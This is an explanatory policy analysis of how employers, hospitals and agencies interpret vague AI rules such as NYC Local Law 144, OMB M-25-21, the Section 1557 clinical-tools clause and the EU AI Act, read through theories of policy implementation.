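# How frontline institutions interpret vague AI governance mandates

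## Vague AI rules and the institutions that must apply them

A vague mandate is a binding rule whose wording leaves the organisation under it to decide whether the rule applies or what would satisfy it. Many rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are vague mandates. Employers in New York City must audit software that "substantially" assists a hiring decision. American hospitals must make "reasonable efforts" against discrimination by clinical tools, and US federal agencies must provide human oversight "suitable" for their more consequential systems. Frontline institutions are the employers, hospitals, school districts, councils, agencies and local enforcement offices that apply such rules to AI systems. They have to decide what the words mean for a particular piece of software, and many of them have no lawyer who follows AI law and no engineer who could examine the product.

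Policy researchers use the term street-level discretion for the freedom that people applying a policy have to decide what it means in practice. The policies here are rules about AI. Other researchers study a separate question, whether software is taking judgement away from caseworkers, police officers and other officials.

### Wording and capacity

A personnel officer or hospital manager applying an AI rule has to decide whether it covers a particular tool, what it requires the institution to do, and how much of that is enough. The institution's judgement on the first question is a scope decision. A rule can be exact on one of these questions and vague on another. For example, a law might specify the test an employer has to run, including the calculations, but leave the employer to work out whether its software is covered.

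If half the employers in a city post no audit, some may have decided in good faith that the law doesn't cover their tools, while others accept that it does and ignore it. A count of missing audits cannot separate the two groups, so it is important to treat how employers interpret the law and whether they comply with it as separate questions.

Interpretive capacity is the staff, expertise, time and access to information that an institution needs to turn a rule's words into a decision it can defend. Institutions can differ in this capacity even when they apply the same rule. New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, is a clear example because two public bodies reviewed the same documents under it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, reviewed 32 bias audits that companies had posted. These audits test whether an automated tool selects or scores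 people differently by sex, race or ethnicity. DCWP found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP's reviewers did not use the department's formal enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, though they could have done both. Because the auditors counted potential violations, some of the gap may reflect honest disagreement about the law, but the unused workbook suggests that much of it does not.

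An agency's capacity to enforce a law can also change without any change to the law's text, as happened with Local Law 144. In November 2026 another law firm's client alert, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), described a DCWP with more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and listed algorithmic decision-making among its early priorities. The firm advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

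An institution that cannot see inside its vendor's product may be unable to apply even a precise rule, and better drafting won't make up for a lack of engineers. A well-staffed institution can interpret loose wording reasonably well.

### Five mandates

Most of the examples come from five rules, which differ in who must interpret them and which of the three questions they leave open.

| Mandate | Who has to interpret it | What the wording leaves open | Position in December 2026 |
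|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, New York City | Employers and employment agencies | Whether a tool "substantially" assists a decision | In force; enforcement staff growing |
| New York State AI policy | State agencies | What counts as a final decision; how much oversight or fairness is enough | Issued January 2024 |
| Memorandum M-25-21, US federal government | Executive agencies | Whether AI is "a principal basis" for a decision; what oversight is "suitable" | Deadline for safeguards passed on 3 April 2026 |
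| Section 1557 rule, 45 CFR 92.210 | Hospitals, clinics, insurers and others with federal health funding | What efforts are "reasonable" | In force; compliance due since 1 May 2025 |
| EU AI Act, human oversight and AI literacy | Organisations that use AI systems | Which overseers are competent; how much literacy is "sufficient" | Oversight duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes Local Law 144 of 2021 as the first law in the nation to regulate automated employment decision tools. The law covers software derived from machine learning, statistics or similar methods that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit results on its website,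 and tell candidates that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

The law is fairly exact about what the auditor calculates. The central figure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no ratio at which an employer must stop using the tool, so an employer with a poor ratio has to decide for itself whether to act. The hardest question is usually whether the law applies at all, and the worked example below depends on the answer.

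New York State's Office of Information Technology Services issued an eight-page AI policy for state agencies in January 2024. It covers all technology systems that use AI, according to Digital Government Hub's *State of New York Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. A conference handout from ECOS (2024), the association of state environmental agencies, sets out the duties. Agency leadership must approve each system, and the agency must enter it in an inventory and give it an "Information Owner". Agencies may not let a system make final decisions automatically, and they must consider human oversight, fairness, transparency, risk and a few other topics.

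The administrative steps are clear enough that an agency can tell, for example, whether it has an inventory. The headings are harder to apply because they list considerations without specifying how much fairness testing a fraud-detection model needs. The ban on automated final decisions is also open to interpretation. If a clerk approves every recommendation in four seconds, an agency could argue that either the clerk or the software made the decision. A local news report, *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight* (2025), describes the State Comptroller's finding that the policy lacks an enforcement mechanism and that agencies must largely work out their responsibilities on their own.

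The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs administrative policy across the US executive branch, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to replace one from 2024. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025) centers on high-impact AI, which it defines as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on matters such as civil rights, access to benefits, or health and safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment and write an impact assessment that someone outside the development team reviews. They must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and let affected people appeal. An agency that cannot meet these minimum practices must stop using the AI.

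These duties are detailed, but their qualifiers leave room for interpretation: oversight "suitable" for the use, a fail-safe "when practicable", and human review of decisions "when appropriate". OMB did anticipate one shortage of capacity. An agency that cannot access a vendor's code, model or data may instead query the service and study the outputs, or send the vendor test data and collect the results.

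Agencies have the most discretion in deciding which uses of AI the rules cover. OMB lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, eligibility for benefits and federal hiring. An official who decides that a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision. But the presumption covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. One agency could therefore decide that its résumé-screening software only informs the hiring panel, so the presumption does not apply, and file nothing. Another agency with the same software could presume that every hiring use is high-impact and document its reasons for an exemption. Both readings have some support in the text. The Chief AI Officer can also waive individual safeguards that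 would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation under it, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), covers "patient care decision support tools". An institution must keep making reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use a measure of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. It must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

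The duty leaves open both what a hospital must do and how much is enough, with no prescribed test, document or threshold. It covers a wide range of tools, including ones that are not automated, such as paper scoring charts. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* reports that the duty also covers the algorithms insurers use for prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before some treatments. Since clinical risk scores commonly use the patient's age, a diligent hospital could end up with a long list of tools. Postcodes are harder to deal with because they can stand in for race without measuring it. A hospital might therefore leave a postcode-based tool off the list, although the general ban on discriminating through such tools would still apply.

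The duty is worded the same for a hospital system and a small physician's practice. But under the regulation, only institutions with fifteen or more employees must appoint a Section 1557 coordinator, so the smallest clinics can have no designated person to work out what the duty requires.

The clause on clinical tools is still law, but related rules have changed. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the regulation so far as they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed the affected provisions in a Federal Register notice (2026). The list does not include the clause on clinical tools, and HHS confirmed that the rest of the regulation remains in force. On 23 July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI, the 1964 civil rights provision on race, colour and national origin.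 Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice produces unequal results, whether or not anyone intended them.

The July announcement does not mention Section 1557. But that section takes its prohibited grounds from Title VI and related statutes, so a hospital lawyer can reasonably ask whether the "risk of discrimination" in the clinical-tools clause still includes unintended racial disparities. The disparities that clinical software produces are rarely intended, so the answer could determine how much a hospital has to mitigate. The prohibitions on sex, age and disability discrimination come from statutes other than Title VI. The department's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces Section 1557, will still weigh statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

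The European Union's AI Act places duties on "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system in their work. For high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in recruitment, education and public benefits, a deployer must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The deployer has to judge how much competence its system and setting require. The company that sells the system usually decides whether it counts as high-risk. Even if the system is for a use the Act lists as high-risk, the company can conclude that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must document its reasoning. The school or council that buys the system will often accept that classification.

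These oversight duties were generally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Any evidence from 2026 about how deployers understand "necessary competence" therefore concerns preparation for a duty that does not yet bind them.

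The AI literacy duty applied earlier, from 2 February 2025. Article 4 of the Act required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff who work with AI have a "sufficient" level of AI literacy, taking account of their training and the context of use. The duty clearly reached well beyond high-risk systems, but almost everything else about it was open, so an institution could argue that either a one-hour video or a six-week course was enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this duty from organisations and having governments encourage literacy instead. Parliament and the member states then negotiated the amendment, so an institution that built its training around the 2025 wording needs to check that training against Article 4 as amended.

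### One hiring tool, two formulas

The New York City rules that implement Local Law 144 narrow "substantially assist or replace" to three situations. A tool falls under the law if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors.

An employer might base 40% of an applicant's total score on software, 35% on an interview and 25% on references. Because the software outweighs each of the other criteria, the law requires an annual audit, a public summary and notices to candidates. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the software, 34% for the interview and 33% for the references, the software no longer carries the most weight. The employer may then conclude that the law does not apply, even though the software and any bias in it are unchanged.

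The change need not alter who gets the job, either. Suppose one applicant scores 95 on the software, 70 in the interview and 75 on references, and a rival scores 40, 80 and 80. Under the first formula the totals are

0.40 × 95 + 0.35 × 70 + 0.25 × 75 = 81.25

for the first applicant and 64 for the rival. Under the second formula they are 79.9 and 66.8. The first applicant wins both times, entirely on the strength of the software, after doing worse with the interviewer and with the referees. This happens because the software spreads the two applicants 55 points apart and the interviewer only 10. On a natural reading of the rule, though, what counts is the percentage in the formula.

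The test also depends only on how the criteria rank by weight, not on how much weight each one carries. A tool that makes up 45% of the total falls outside it if an interview makes up the other 55%, while a tool at 24% falls inside if four other criteria carry 19% each. If the software and an interview each carry 40%, the software seems to fall outside, since it does not outweigh every other criterion.

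The law could still apply to the employer with the 33% formula. If a manager had chosen the rival candidate after the interviews and then switched because of the software score, the tool may have overruled a human judgement, and the law would apply. Whether that happened depends on what the manager was thinking, which the employer may never have written down. Many employers have no formula, only a recruiter who looks at a score and a résumé together. DLA Piper calls the scope analysis "highly fact-specific" and advises employers to work out with a lawyer how they weigh each tool's output in practice.

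The city's test is precise for an AI rule, but it is still open to interpretation because the employer controls the facts that decide it and is often the only one who knows them. An outsider who sees the 33% formula cannot tell whether the employer chose it to avoid an audit or because it thought interviews deserved more weight. The federal memo could also give a different answer for the same tool. Hiring for federal jobs is on OMB's list, and a score worth a third of the total could well be *a* principal basis for a decision without being the largest one.

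### Three predictions

Research on how organisations carry out policy gives reasons to expect three patterns among institutions under vague mandates. Each can be stated as a testable hypothesis.

The first prediction is divergence, meaning that institutions under the same rule interpret it differently in comparable cases. For example, two hospitals might use the same risk score for the same purpose on similar patients, but one lists the tool as needing mitigation and the other has never listed it. It would not be divergence if the hospitals put different amounts of work into the score because one used it to admit patients and the other to schedule follow-up calls, since a standard of reasonable efforts is meant to allow that. The prediction fails if people who receive identical facts mostly give the same answer, or if differences between institutions largely disappear once a researcher accounts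 for what their tools do.

Box-ticking, also called symbolic compliance, means producing the form, policy or committee that a rule suggests without changing how the institution chooses, uses or checks AI. A missing bias audit is not box-ticking, because the institution has either broken the rule or decided that it does not apply. Sparse paperwork alone proves little, because an employer whose tool was already sound may have had nothing to change. Evidence of box-ticking must therefore cover the institution's conduct as well as its paperwork. If institutions that adopted AI policies went on to drop tools, reset thresholds or block purchases more often than similar institutions without them, that would count against the prediction of box-ticking.

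The remaining prediction is that informal norms will emerge, meaning shared readings of a rule that no lawmaker issued but that institutions treat as what the rule requires. These norms may come from intermediaries (vendors, law firms, consultants, auditors and professional associations) that tell institutions what a rule means. Common wording in two hospitals' policies is weak evidence, because both may have copied the regulation. Stronger evidence would be a requirement that appears in many policies but not in the law or official guidance, and that staff believe is compulsory. The prediction is wrong if shared requirements turn out to come from regulators, or if institutions borrow a template and then freely depart from it.

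The claim that institutions will read a vague rule differently conflicts with the claim that informal norms will bring their readings together. A theory that predicts both without saying when each applies is consistent with any result. The claims become testable if they specify timing or grouping. For example, readings might scatter in a rule's first years and then converge, or institutions might agree with others that share their vendor or law firm and disagree with the rest. Testing for convergence requires data on the same rule from more than one point in time.

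Another check is to compare well-staffed and poorly staffed institutions working under the same text. If the poorly staffed ones vary much more in their interpretations and do much more box-ticking, a shortage of staff and expertise probably explains a good part of the problem, and more precise drafting alone would leave much of it in place. If large hospital systems with their own lawyers and data scientists vary as widely as small clinics, the wording is the more likely cause.

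## What theories of policy implementation predict

A hospital can misread a rule because its compliance officer had only ten minutes for it, assumed it was just another privacy rule, or got a bad explanation from a consultant. More staff would probably fix the hurried reading but might not fix the bad advice. Since the 1970s, researchers who study how governments carry out policy have proposed several mechanisms like these, which lead to somewhat different predictions about divergence, box-ticking and informal norms. Most of these researchers studied jobs programmes, welfare, schools or policing, so their theories need some adjusting to fit a rule about software.

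### A chain of decisions

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973), the usual starting point, follows the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, as it tried to create jobs in Oakland, California. The project looked easy because nearly everyone agreed with it and it was well funded, yet it produced almost nothing of use (O'Toole 2004). Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that more ambitious programmes would probably do worse.

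Their explanation is partly arithmetic. A programme passes through a series of decision points, and at each one somebody has to give a clearance, an agreement without which the programme stalls. As Contemporary Thinkers' summary of *Implementation* puts it, the chance of success drops sharply as the clearances multiply, even under nearly ideal conditions. If a policy needs ten decisions and each goes as intended 90% of the time, the chance that all ten do is

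0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Carrying out an AI rule can realistically take ten steps. Under the Section 1557 duty on clinical tools, for example, someone at the hospital has to notice the rule, and a manager has to assign the job to a named person. Departments have to report their tools, including paper scoring charts. The named person has to ask vendors which inputs each tool uses, and the vendors have to answer. Someone then has to judge which tools carry a risk of discrimination, choose a remedy, and persuade the clinical department to accept it. Clinicians have to follow the remedy, and someone has to check again the following year. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, about one hospital in three completes them all, even if no one opposes the rule.

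Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the decisions are independent. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) describes the resulting paradox, in which the model makes the success of any federal programme look surprising. Bowen had already relaxed the independence assumption, which changes the answer a great deal.

When 90% of hospitals succeed at each of ten steps, the share that completes all ten can be anywhere from zero to 90%. If the same tenth of hospitals fail at every step because nobody there reads federal rules, the other 90% complete all ten. But no hospital completes the list if a different tenth fail at each step, because every hospital then fails once.

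Early success can also make later success more likely. If the first decision has a 90% chance of success and each later one has a 98% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, all ten succeed about 75% of the time. Second attempts also help. If every decision has a 90% chance and a compliance officer can ask once more after a refusal, at the same odds, all ten succeed about 90% of the time.

Failures to implement AI rules should be distributed differently in small clinics and large hospital systems. In a small clinic, one manager makes nearly all the decisions, so a clinic that completes one step should be more likely to complete the next. Clinics should therefore split into those that do almost everything and those that do almost nothing. In a large hospital system, separate departments make the decisions, so most systems should complete most steps, but few should complete all of them.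 If each of ten independent steps has a 90% chance of success, about 99% of hospital systems would complete at least seven.

The model counts departures from a known target, which is a greater weakness for vague mandates than for the Oakland project. A federal agency either did or didn't have someone outside the development team review its impact assessment, so the model suits that part of OMB's memo. But a hospital that leaves a postcode-based tool off its list may have failed at a step or may have read the rule correctly, and the model has no way to count such a case. It predicts that work will go unfinished, but does little to explain why two hospitals that both finish would disagree about what the rule means.

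### Routines that become the rule

Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) studies teachers, police officers, social workers, lower-court judges and legal-aid lawyers, who deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion. They are trained to treat each case on its merits, but their working conditions prevent it. Resources are chronically short, demand grows to absorb any new supply, and goals are vague or conflicting. Success is hard to measure, and clients mostly have no choice about using the service.

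Lipsky describes severe shortages. A legal-aid lawyer might be responsible for 80 to 100 clients but actively working for only about a dozen. An observer in one court found that 72% of cases took a minute or less. Under that pressure, workers can't stop to consider whether looking for more information would be worth the time. They sort people into categories and apply a standard treatment to each category. Citizens encounter only that treatment, so these routines, in Lipsky's words, "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

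The same can happen to an AI rule. Imagine a hospital compliance officer who has 150 clinical tools to review and four hours a week to review them. At two hours a tool, the list would take 75 weeks. The officer might sensibly stop reading technical documentation and ask only whether the vendor says the product is fair and whether a clinician sees the output. A tool passes if both answers are yes. Neither question appears in the federal regulation, but at this hospital they are now the test of a reasonable effort.

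The routine also protects the officer. PA Times' *Ambiguity and Accountability* points out that discretion without firm guidance leaves public servants open to second-guessing, which they find stressful. So they write standard operating procedures or accept ones that others write for them. An officer with a checklist can point to it when asked why a biased tool passed review.

People without formal authority over a decision can also end up making it. Lipsky mentions doctors who informally left dosage decisions to ward attendants, and judges who left sentencing to probation officers. Similarly, a council's AI committee might formally make every scope decision, while the analyst who reads the intake forms decides which tools the committee sees.

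Extra staff may not give each case more time, because demand rises with supply. Lipsky compares this to the Long Island Expressway, where each added lane drew more drivers until the traffic jam came back, and reports that requests for city services in Boston rose by a third when the city opened neighbourhood offices. An AI review office that starts answering within a week will probably receive requests that departments used to keep to themselves. This makes the theory harder to test, because if a city doubles its reviewers and the reviews stay shallow, a defender of the theory can reply that the workload doubled too. A fair test therefore has to measure hours per tool reviewed, not just headcount.

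Lipsky also limited the theory to offices with the working conditions it describes, so a welfare office in a small, stable city might behave quite differently from one in a large city. Many of the people who interpret AI rules are personnel managers and privacy officers who rarely meet the public. They are short of time and have vague goals, but they don't have involuntary clients, unless one counts the departments that need their approval. The theory probably fits a caseworker who uses benefits software better than it fits the official who decides whether a rule covers that software. It should not apply to an employer with two tools and a full-time reviewer. If such an employer relies on the same shortcuts as an overloaded one, something other than workload explains them.

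### Ambiguity and conflict

By the 1980s implementation research had split into two camps. *What determines the success or failure of policy experiments?* (2026), a study of health reform pilots in China, describes how top-down researchers stressed clear goals, sufficient resources and good communication from policymakers, while bottom-up researchers such as Lipsky stressed the discretion of local staff. Matland (1995), in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature*, proposed that either camp could be right, depending on how ambiguous the policy's goals and means are and how much conflict it causes. Conflict here means that more than one organisation sees the policy as directly relevant to its interests and that their views of it are incompatible.

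Combining the two properties gives four types of implementation. The examples of each type come from *Understanding the implementation of evidence-informed policies and practices from a policy perspective*, a review of health-policy research.

| Type | Ambiguity | Conflict | What decides the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Whether the central authority has the information, resources and sanctions to carry the policy out | Eradicating smallpox |
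| Political | Low | High | Who has the power to impose a view | Public transit |
| Experimental | High | Low | Which people and resources each site happens to have | Head Start, the US preschool programme |
| Symbolic | High | High | Which local coalition is strongest | Setting up youth employment agencies |

The four types are regions on two continuous scales, so they blend gradually into one another. Results should be fairly uniform across sites under administrative implementation but vary under experimental and symbolic implementation, where ambiguity also makes compliance hard to monitor.

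New York State's AI policy for its agencies mostly fits the experimental type. *Walking the tightrope*, a study of Swedish local politicians, classifies a national policy on evidence-based social care as experimental because its goals and means are vague and few people dispute the solutions. Similarly, hardly anyone in a state agency will object to fairness or human oversight in principle, and New York's policy doesn't specify how much of either is enough. Matland's model predicts that the result will then depend on who happens to work at each agency. An agency with a data scientist may test its fraud model on different groups of claimants, while an agency without one may write a paragraph about fairness. If an agency had to give up a system it relied on, conflict would rise and the prediction would change.

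Local Law 144 is harder to classify because its parts fall into different categories. Once an employer accepts that the law covers its hiring software, the audit calculations are fairly exact, but the employer still has a conflict of interest because it pays for an audit that may make an unflattering ratio public. This is political implementation, and the outcome should depend on the city's power to inspect and fine. Whether the law covers the software is both ambiguous and contested, which makes that question a case of symbolic implementation. The outcome there should depend on whether the recruiters who want the tool, the lawyers who worry about the penalty, or the vendor's sales staff prevail within the company. The city's new enforcement staff should therefore improve audits among employers who already accept the law before they settle what "weight" means for a recruiter who uses no formula.

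The model does little to prevent researchers from fitting the label to the result. They can call a policy experimental after finding that agencies vary, or administrative after finding that they are uniform. The model's predictions can be tested only if researchers classify the mandate before looking at the outcomes.

A mandate with high ambiguity may only appear to have low conflict. *Using a Stages Model to Reveal the Politics*, a commentary on health policy, notes that policymakers often adopt ambiguous wording to win the support of groups that disagree. In that case, a vague rule may meet little opposition only because each group has read its own preference into it. The disagreement would reappear when an agency or employer had to do something specific, and a mandate that looked experimental would start to work like a symbolic one.

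How ambiguous a policy seems also depends partly on who reads it, as one application of the model found. *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait* (Garashi, Steinke and Schafheutle, 2021) draws on interviews with 56 people about policies for monitoring drug side effects. Most were pharmacists, and 38 worked for drug companies. In Jordan and Oman, the policy seemed mostly clear to those who had to carry it out. In Kuwait, every member of the national monitoring centre called the policy clear, but many of the company staff who had to follow it disagreed.

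Participants in Jordan and Oman attributed the clarity to guidance from decision-makers, training, involvement in developing the policy, and a plan with timelines and monitoring. The comparison can't show that these measures caused it, because Jordan and Oman had also run their systems for longer than Kuwait, which gave companies there more time to work out what the regulator wanted. Still, the gap inside Kuwait suggests that a regulator's description of its own AI rule as clear is weak evidence that a school district will find it clear.

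### What readers already know, and who teaches them

Besides workload and conflict, misunderstanding can cause implementation to diverge from policy. Spillane, Reiser and Reimer (2002), who study education, use cognitive science to explain how this happens, in an account usually called sensemaking. Teachers and officials interpret a new policy by connecting it to what they already know, believe and have experienced. In doing so, they may keep the surface of the instruction but miss its point, and then act on that interpretation in good faith. A reform can therefore fail through misunderstanding even when the people carrying it out support it and have time for it.

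The earlier research behind this was small-scale. *A Cognitive Perspective on the Role of the Local Educational Agency* (Spillane, 1998) compared two school districts under the same state policy on teaching and argued that local policymakers' different understandings of the reform helped explain their different responses. A comparison of two districts can show that this mechanism is possible, but not how common it is. *Out of sync* drew on interviews with 45 people involved in a hospital funding reform in Ontario, Canada, and also found that their mental models of the reform differed.

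People can easily misread AI rules because many of the words already have a meaning in their profession. A data scientist may take "bias" to mean a difference in error rates between groups, while an employment lawyer may think of selection rates and a nurse of a prejudiced colleague. A privacy officer who reads that the hospital must make reasonable efforts to "identify" certain tools may take this as the familiar task of keeping a register. The officer could do this thoroughly without reducing anyone's risk. To an outsider, that would look like box-ticking, even though the officer was trying to comply.

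If a researcher gave officials from several hospitals the same case file and a free afternoon to read it, workload theories predict that most of their disagreement would disappear, because it came from haste. Sensemaking theories predict that disagreement would persist and follow the officials' professional training. They also imply that a larger compliance team could disagree even more, since its members would have more varied backgrounds.

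Hill (2003), in *Understanding Implementation*, asked where implementers learn what a policy requires of them. The written policy often doesn't make this clear, so they learn it from professional associations, academics, trainers and consultants outside government. These groups interpret and publicise the legislation, recommend specific practices, and train staff in the skills those practices need. They also give staff reasons to carry out the policy, which matters in workplaces with many competing demands, where a policy that nobody argues for may be put off.

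Hill's evidence comes from community policing, which may be a more favorable setting than AI compliance because the advisers on Hill's list mostly had an interest in seeing the reform happen. An employer who wants to know whether Local Law 144 covers its screening software may ask the vendor, which would prefer the answer to be no. Law firms, by contrast, have an incentive to advise caution. So what employers are taught should depend on who teaches them, and two employers with the same tool could get opposite answers.

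Hill's account gives a reason why institutions in the same group might interpret a mandate similarly while interpretations differ between groups. A researcher could check this by grouping hospitals by law firm or software vendor and comparing variation within and between groups. Institutions with no adviser may do nothing.

One theory explains box-ticking as a way for organisations to look legitimate. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper proposing a framework for AI governance, cites the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan's argument that organisations adopt structures that signal conformity to accepted rules. A regulator, journalist or client can see a committee or a published policy, but almost nobody can see a better threshold in a scoring model. An organisation that needs to look legitimate therefore has good reason to set up the committee, whether or not it improves the threshold.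 The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman extended this argument to ambiguous civil rights laws, which organisations came to define through their own practices.

The same paper notes a limitation of nearly all this research. Implementation studies often follow one statute through the agencies that administer it, but AI rules are spread over instruments of different legal force. A hospital in New York City could be subject to both the federal clause on clinical tools and the city's hiring law. Its staff may well create one form for both, and each rule would then affect how they read the other. None of the theories above does much to explain this interaction.

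### The case for leaving rules open

Most of this work treats vagueness as a cost. There is a serious argument that it is unavoidable and, within limits, useful.

Legal scholars use "open texture" to mean that a general rule will always meet cases its drafters did not foresee. In *Legal Compliance and the Open Texture of Law*, Lanamäki, Viljanen and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to the EU AI Act. They argue that organisations must plan for compliance while the law's meaning is still uncertain, because someone has to interpret a rule before anyone can design a way to follow it. Local Law 144 clearly covers software that rejects applicants without human involvement. It is less clear whether it covers a chatbot that answers applicants' questions and records which of them sounded keen. Drafters could add a sentence about chatbots, but later products would raise new questions.

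More detailed rules can even create new questions of interpretation. When the city's rules defined "substantially assist", recruiters who use no scoring formula had to work out what "weight" meant in the definition.

If some cases will be unclear under any wording, someone has to resolve them. Drafters can do it in advance, before they have seen the products, or institutions and regulators can do it later, when they know the actual systems and the setting. A rule on human oversight that fits a radiology department may be absurd in a school admissions office, and staff in each place know things about their work that a legislature doesn't. On this view, some divergence is a sign that the rule is working, since different settings need different measures.

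*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) uses a diagram from the sociologist James Coleman, shaped roughly like a bathtub, to describe how the learning could happen under the EU AI Act. The legislation, at the top, requires organisations that build and use AI to turn its general words into specific practices. These organisations compare their experiences with each other and with regulators. What they learn then passes up through supervisory authorities, standards bodies and the EU's AI Office to the European Commission, which can revise the detailed rules or propose amendments.

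The central example is a small company that makes recruitment software and joins a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a public authority supervises the development and testing of a system. The company proposes a design and a way to test it, the authority responds with its interpretation of the law, and the company adjusts. After several rounds, they reach a provisional understanding of what counts as, say, sufficient robustness or human oversight, and record it in a joint exit report that others can use. This process depends on some initial uncertainty about what the law requires.

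Deckenbrunnen and colleagues want legal certainty in the long run. They regard the uncertain period as temporary and reject it as an excuse for deliberately underspecified rules. They worry that a standard written before anyone understands the systems will fit the next generation badly, and that regulators will have to patch it with further specifications, which increases fragmentation. Large companies also tend to have more people involved in writing standards, and may steer them towards what is cheap to implement and away from stronger protection of rights.

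The usual account is that organisations tick boxes because the rule is too vague to require anything more. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues instead expect box-ticking when powerful participants close the discussion prematurely, because organisations then have a list to satisfy and no reason to think about its purpose. After a regulator issues a detailed checklist, box-ticking should decline if it comes mostly from vague wording and get worse if it comes from early closure.

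In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), the British legal scholar Julia Black observed that regulating through broad principles instead of detailed rules can backfire. Firms that are unsure how a regulator will judge them may play safe and all do the same conventional thing. A flexible rule could therefore produce uniformity without anyone having learned much. A researcher who finds that hospitals have converged on one reading of a mandate would still need to know whether they tested the alternatives or just copied the safest example.

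Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's work on experimentalist governance, including *Learning from Difference* (2008), describes the conditions for local discretion as a cycle. Central and local bodies together set broad goals and provisional measures of progress. Local bodies get wide freedom to pursue the goals in their own way, but they must report regularly on their performance and let their peers compare the results. The participants then revise the goals and measures based on the results, and the cycle repeats. Local discretion is justified only if the local bodies meet their obligation to report.

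Some AI mandates let the issuing authority learn more than others about how they are interpreted. The waivers and exemption summaries that OMB requires show it some of how federal agencies are reading its memo. But an agency that decides the high-impact presumption never applied files nothing. Local Law 144 has the same gap, because an employer that concludes the law does not cover its software publishes no audit or explanation. The city therefore has no record of the decisions it most needs to learn from. The Section 1557 clause prescribes no report on clinical tools, so hospitals could be interpreting "reasonable efforts" in many different ways without anyone comparing them.

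The learning theory also assumes that frontline institutions have considerable capacity. A company in a sandbox has engineers who can change the product and a regulator who answers questions, but a school district that bought a finished product has neither, and sandboxes can take only a limited number of participants. The theory is also largely untested in this setting. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts they use to explain the negotiation come from other kinds of collaborative work, and that it is not yet clear how well they fit regulation. The case for open rules therefore seems strongest where an institution has the capacity to interpret a rule and a regulator that collects the results, and weakest for small clinics and councils that have neither.

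### Findings that would count against each theory

Any test of these theories is difficult because the mandates are recent. Sabatier (1986), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research*, argued that the usual study period of four to six years misses much of what matters in policymaking. The city's hiring law dates from 2021, and the other four mandates are younger in their present form. Nearly every theory, including the theory of regulatory learning, predicts that institutions would interpret the mandates differently in 2026, so such differences do little to separate the explanations. Evidence about who diverges from whom, and about what happens when time, training or guidance changes, is more informative.

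| Theory | Pattern it predicts under AI rules | Finding that would embarrass it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressman and Wildavsky, chain of decisions | Many institutions start the work and few finish it; rules that need more approvals do worse | Completion rates are no lower for duties with many steps than for duties with few |
| Lipsky, routines under pressure | Overloaded staff replace the rule's test with shortcuts, and the shortcuts become the rule in practice | Staff with few tools and ample time per tool use the same shortcuts |
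| Matland, ambiguity and conflict | Uniform results where a rule is clear and uncontested; results that vary by site where it is vague | Institutions with very different staff and resources carry out a vague rule in the same way, without outside guidance |
| Spillane and colleagues, sensemaking | Readings follow professional background, even among willing staff with time to think | Lawyers, clinicians and engineers given the same case mostly agree |
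| Hill, outside teachers | Institutions that share an adviser share a reading | Clients of one law firm or vendor differ as much as clients of different ones |
| Meyer and Rowan, signals of conformity | Visible policies and committees spread while the choice and use of AI stay the same | Institutions that set up committees drop or change tools more often than similar ones that did not |
| Lanamäki and colleagues, open texture | Disputes about new kinds of tool continue however detailed the wording | A more detailed rule ends disagreement, including about products its drafters had not seen |
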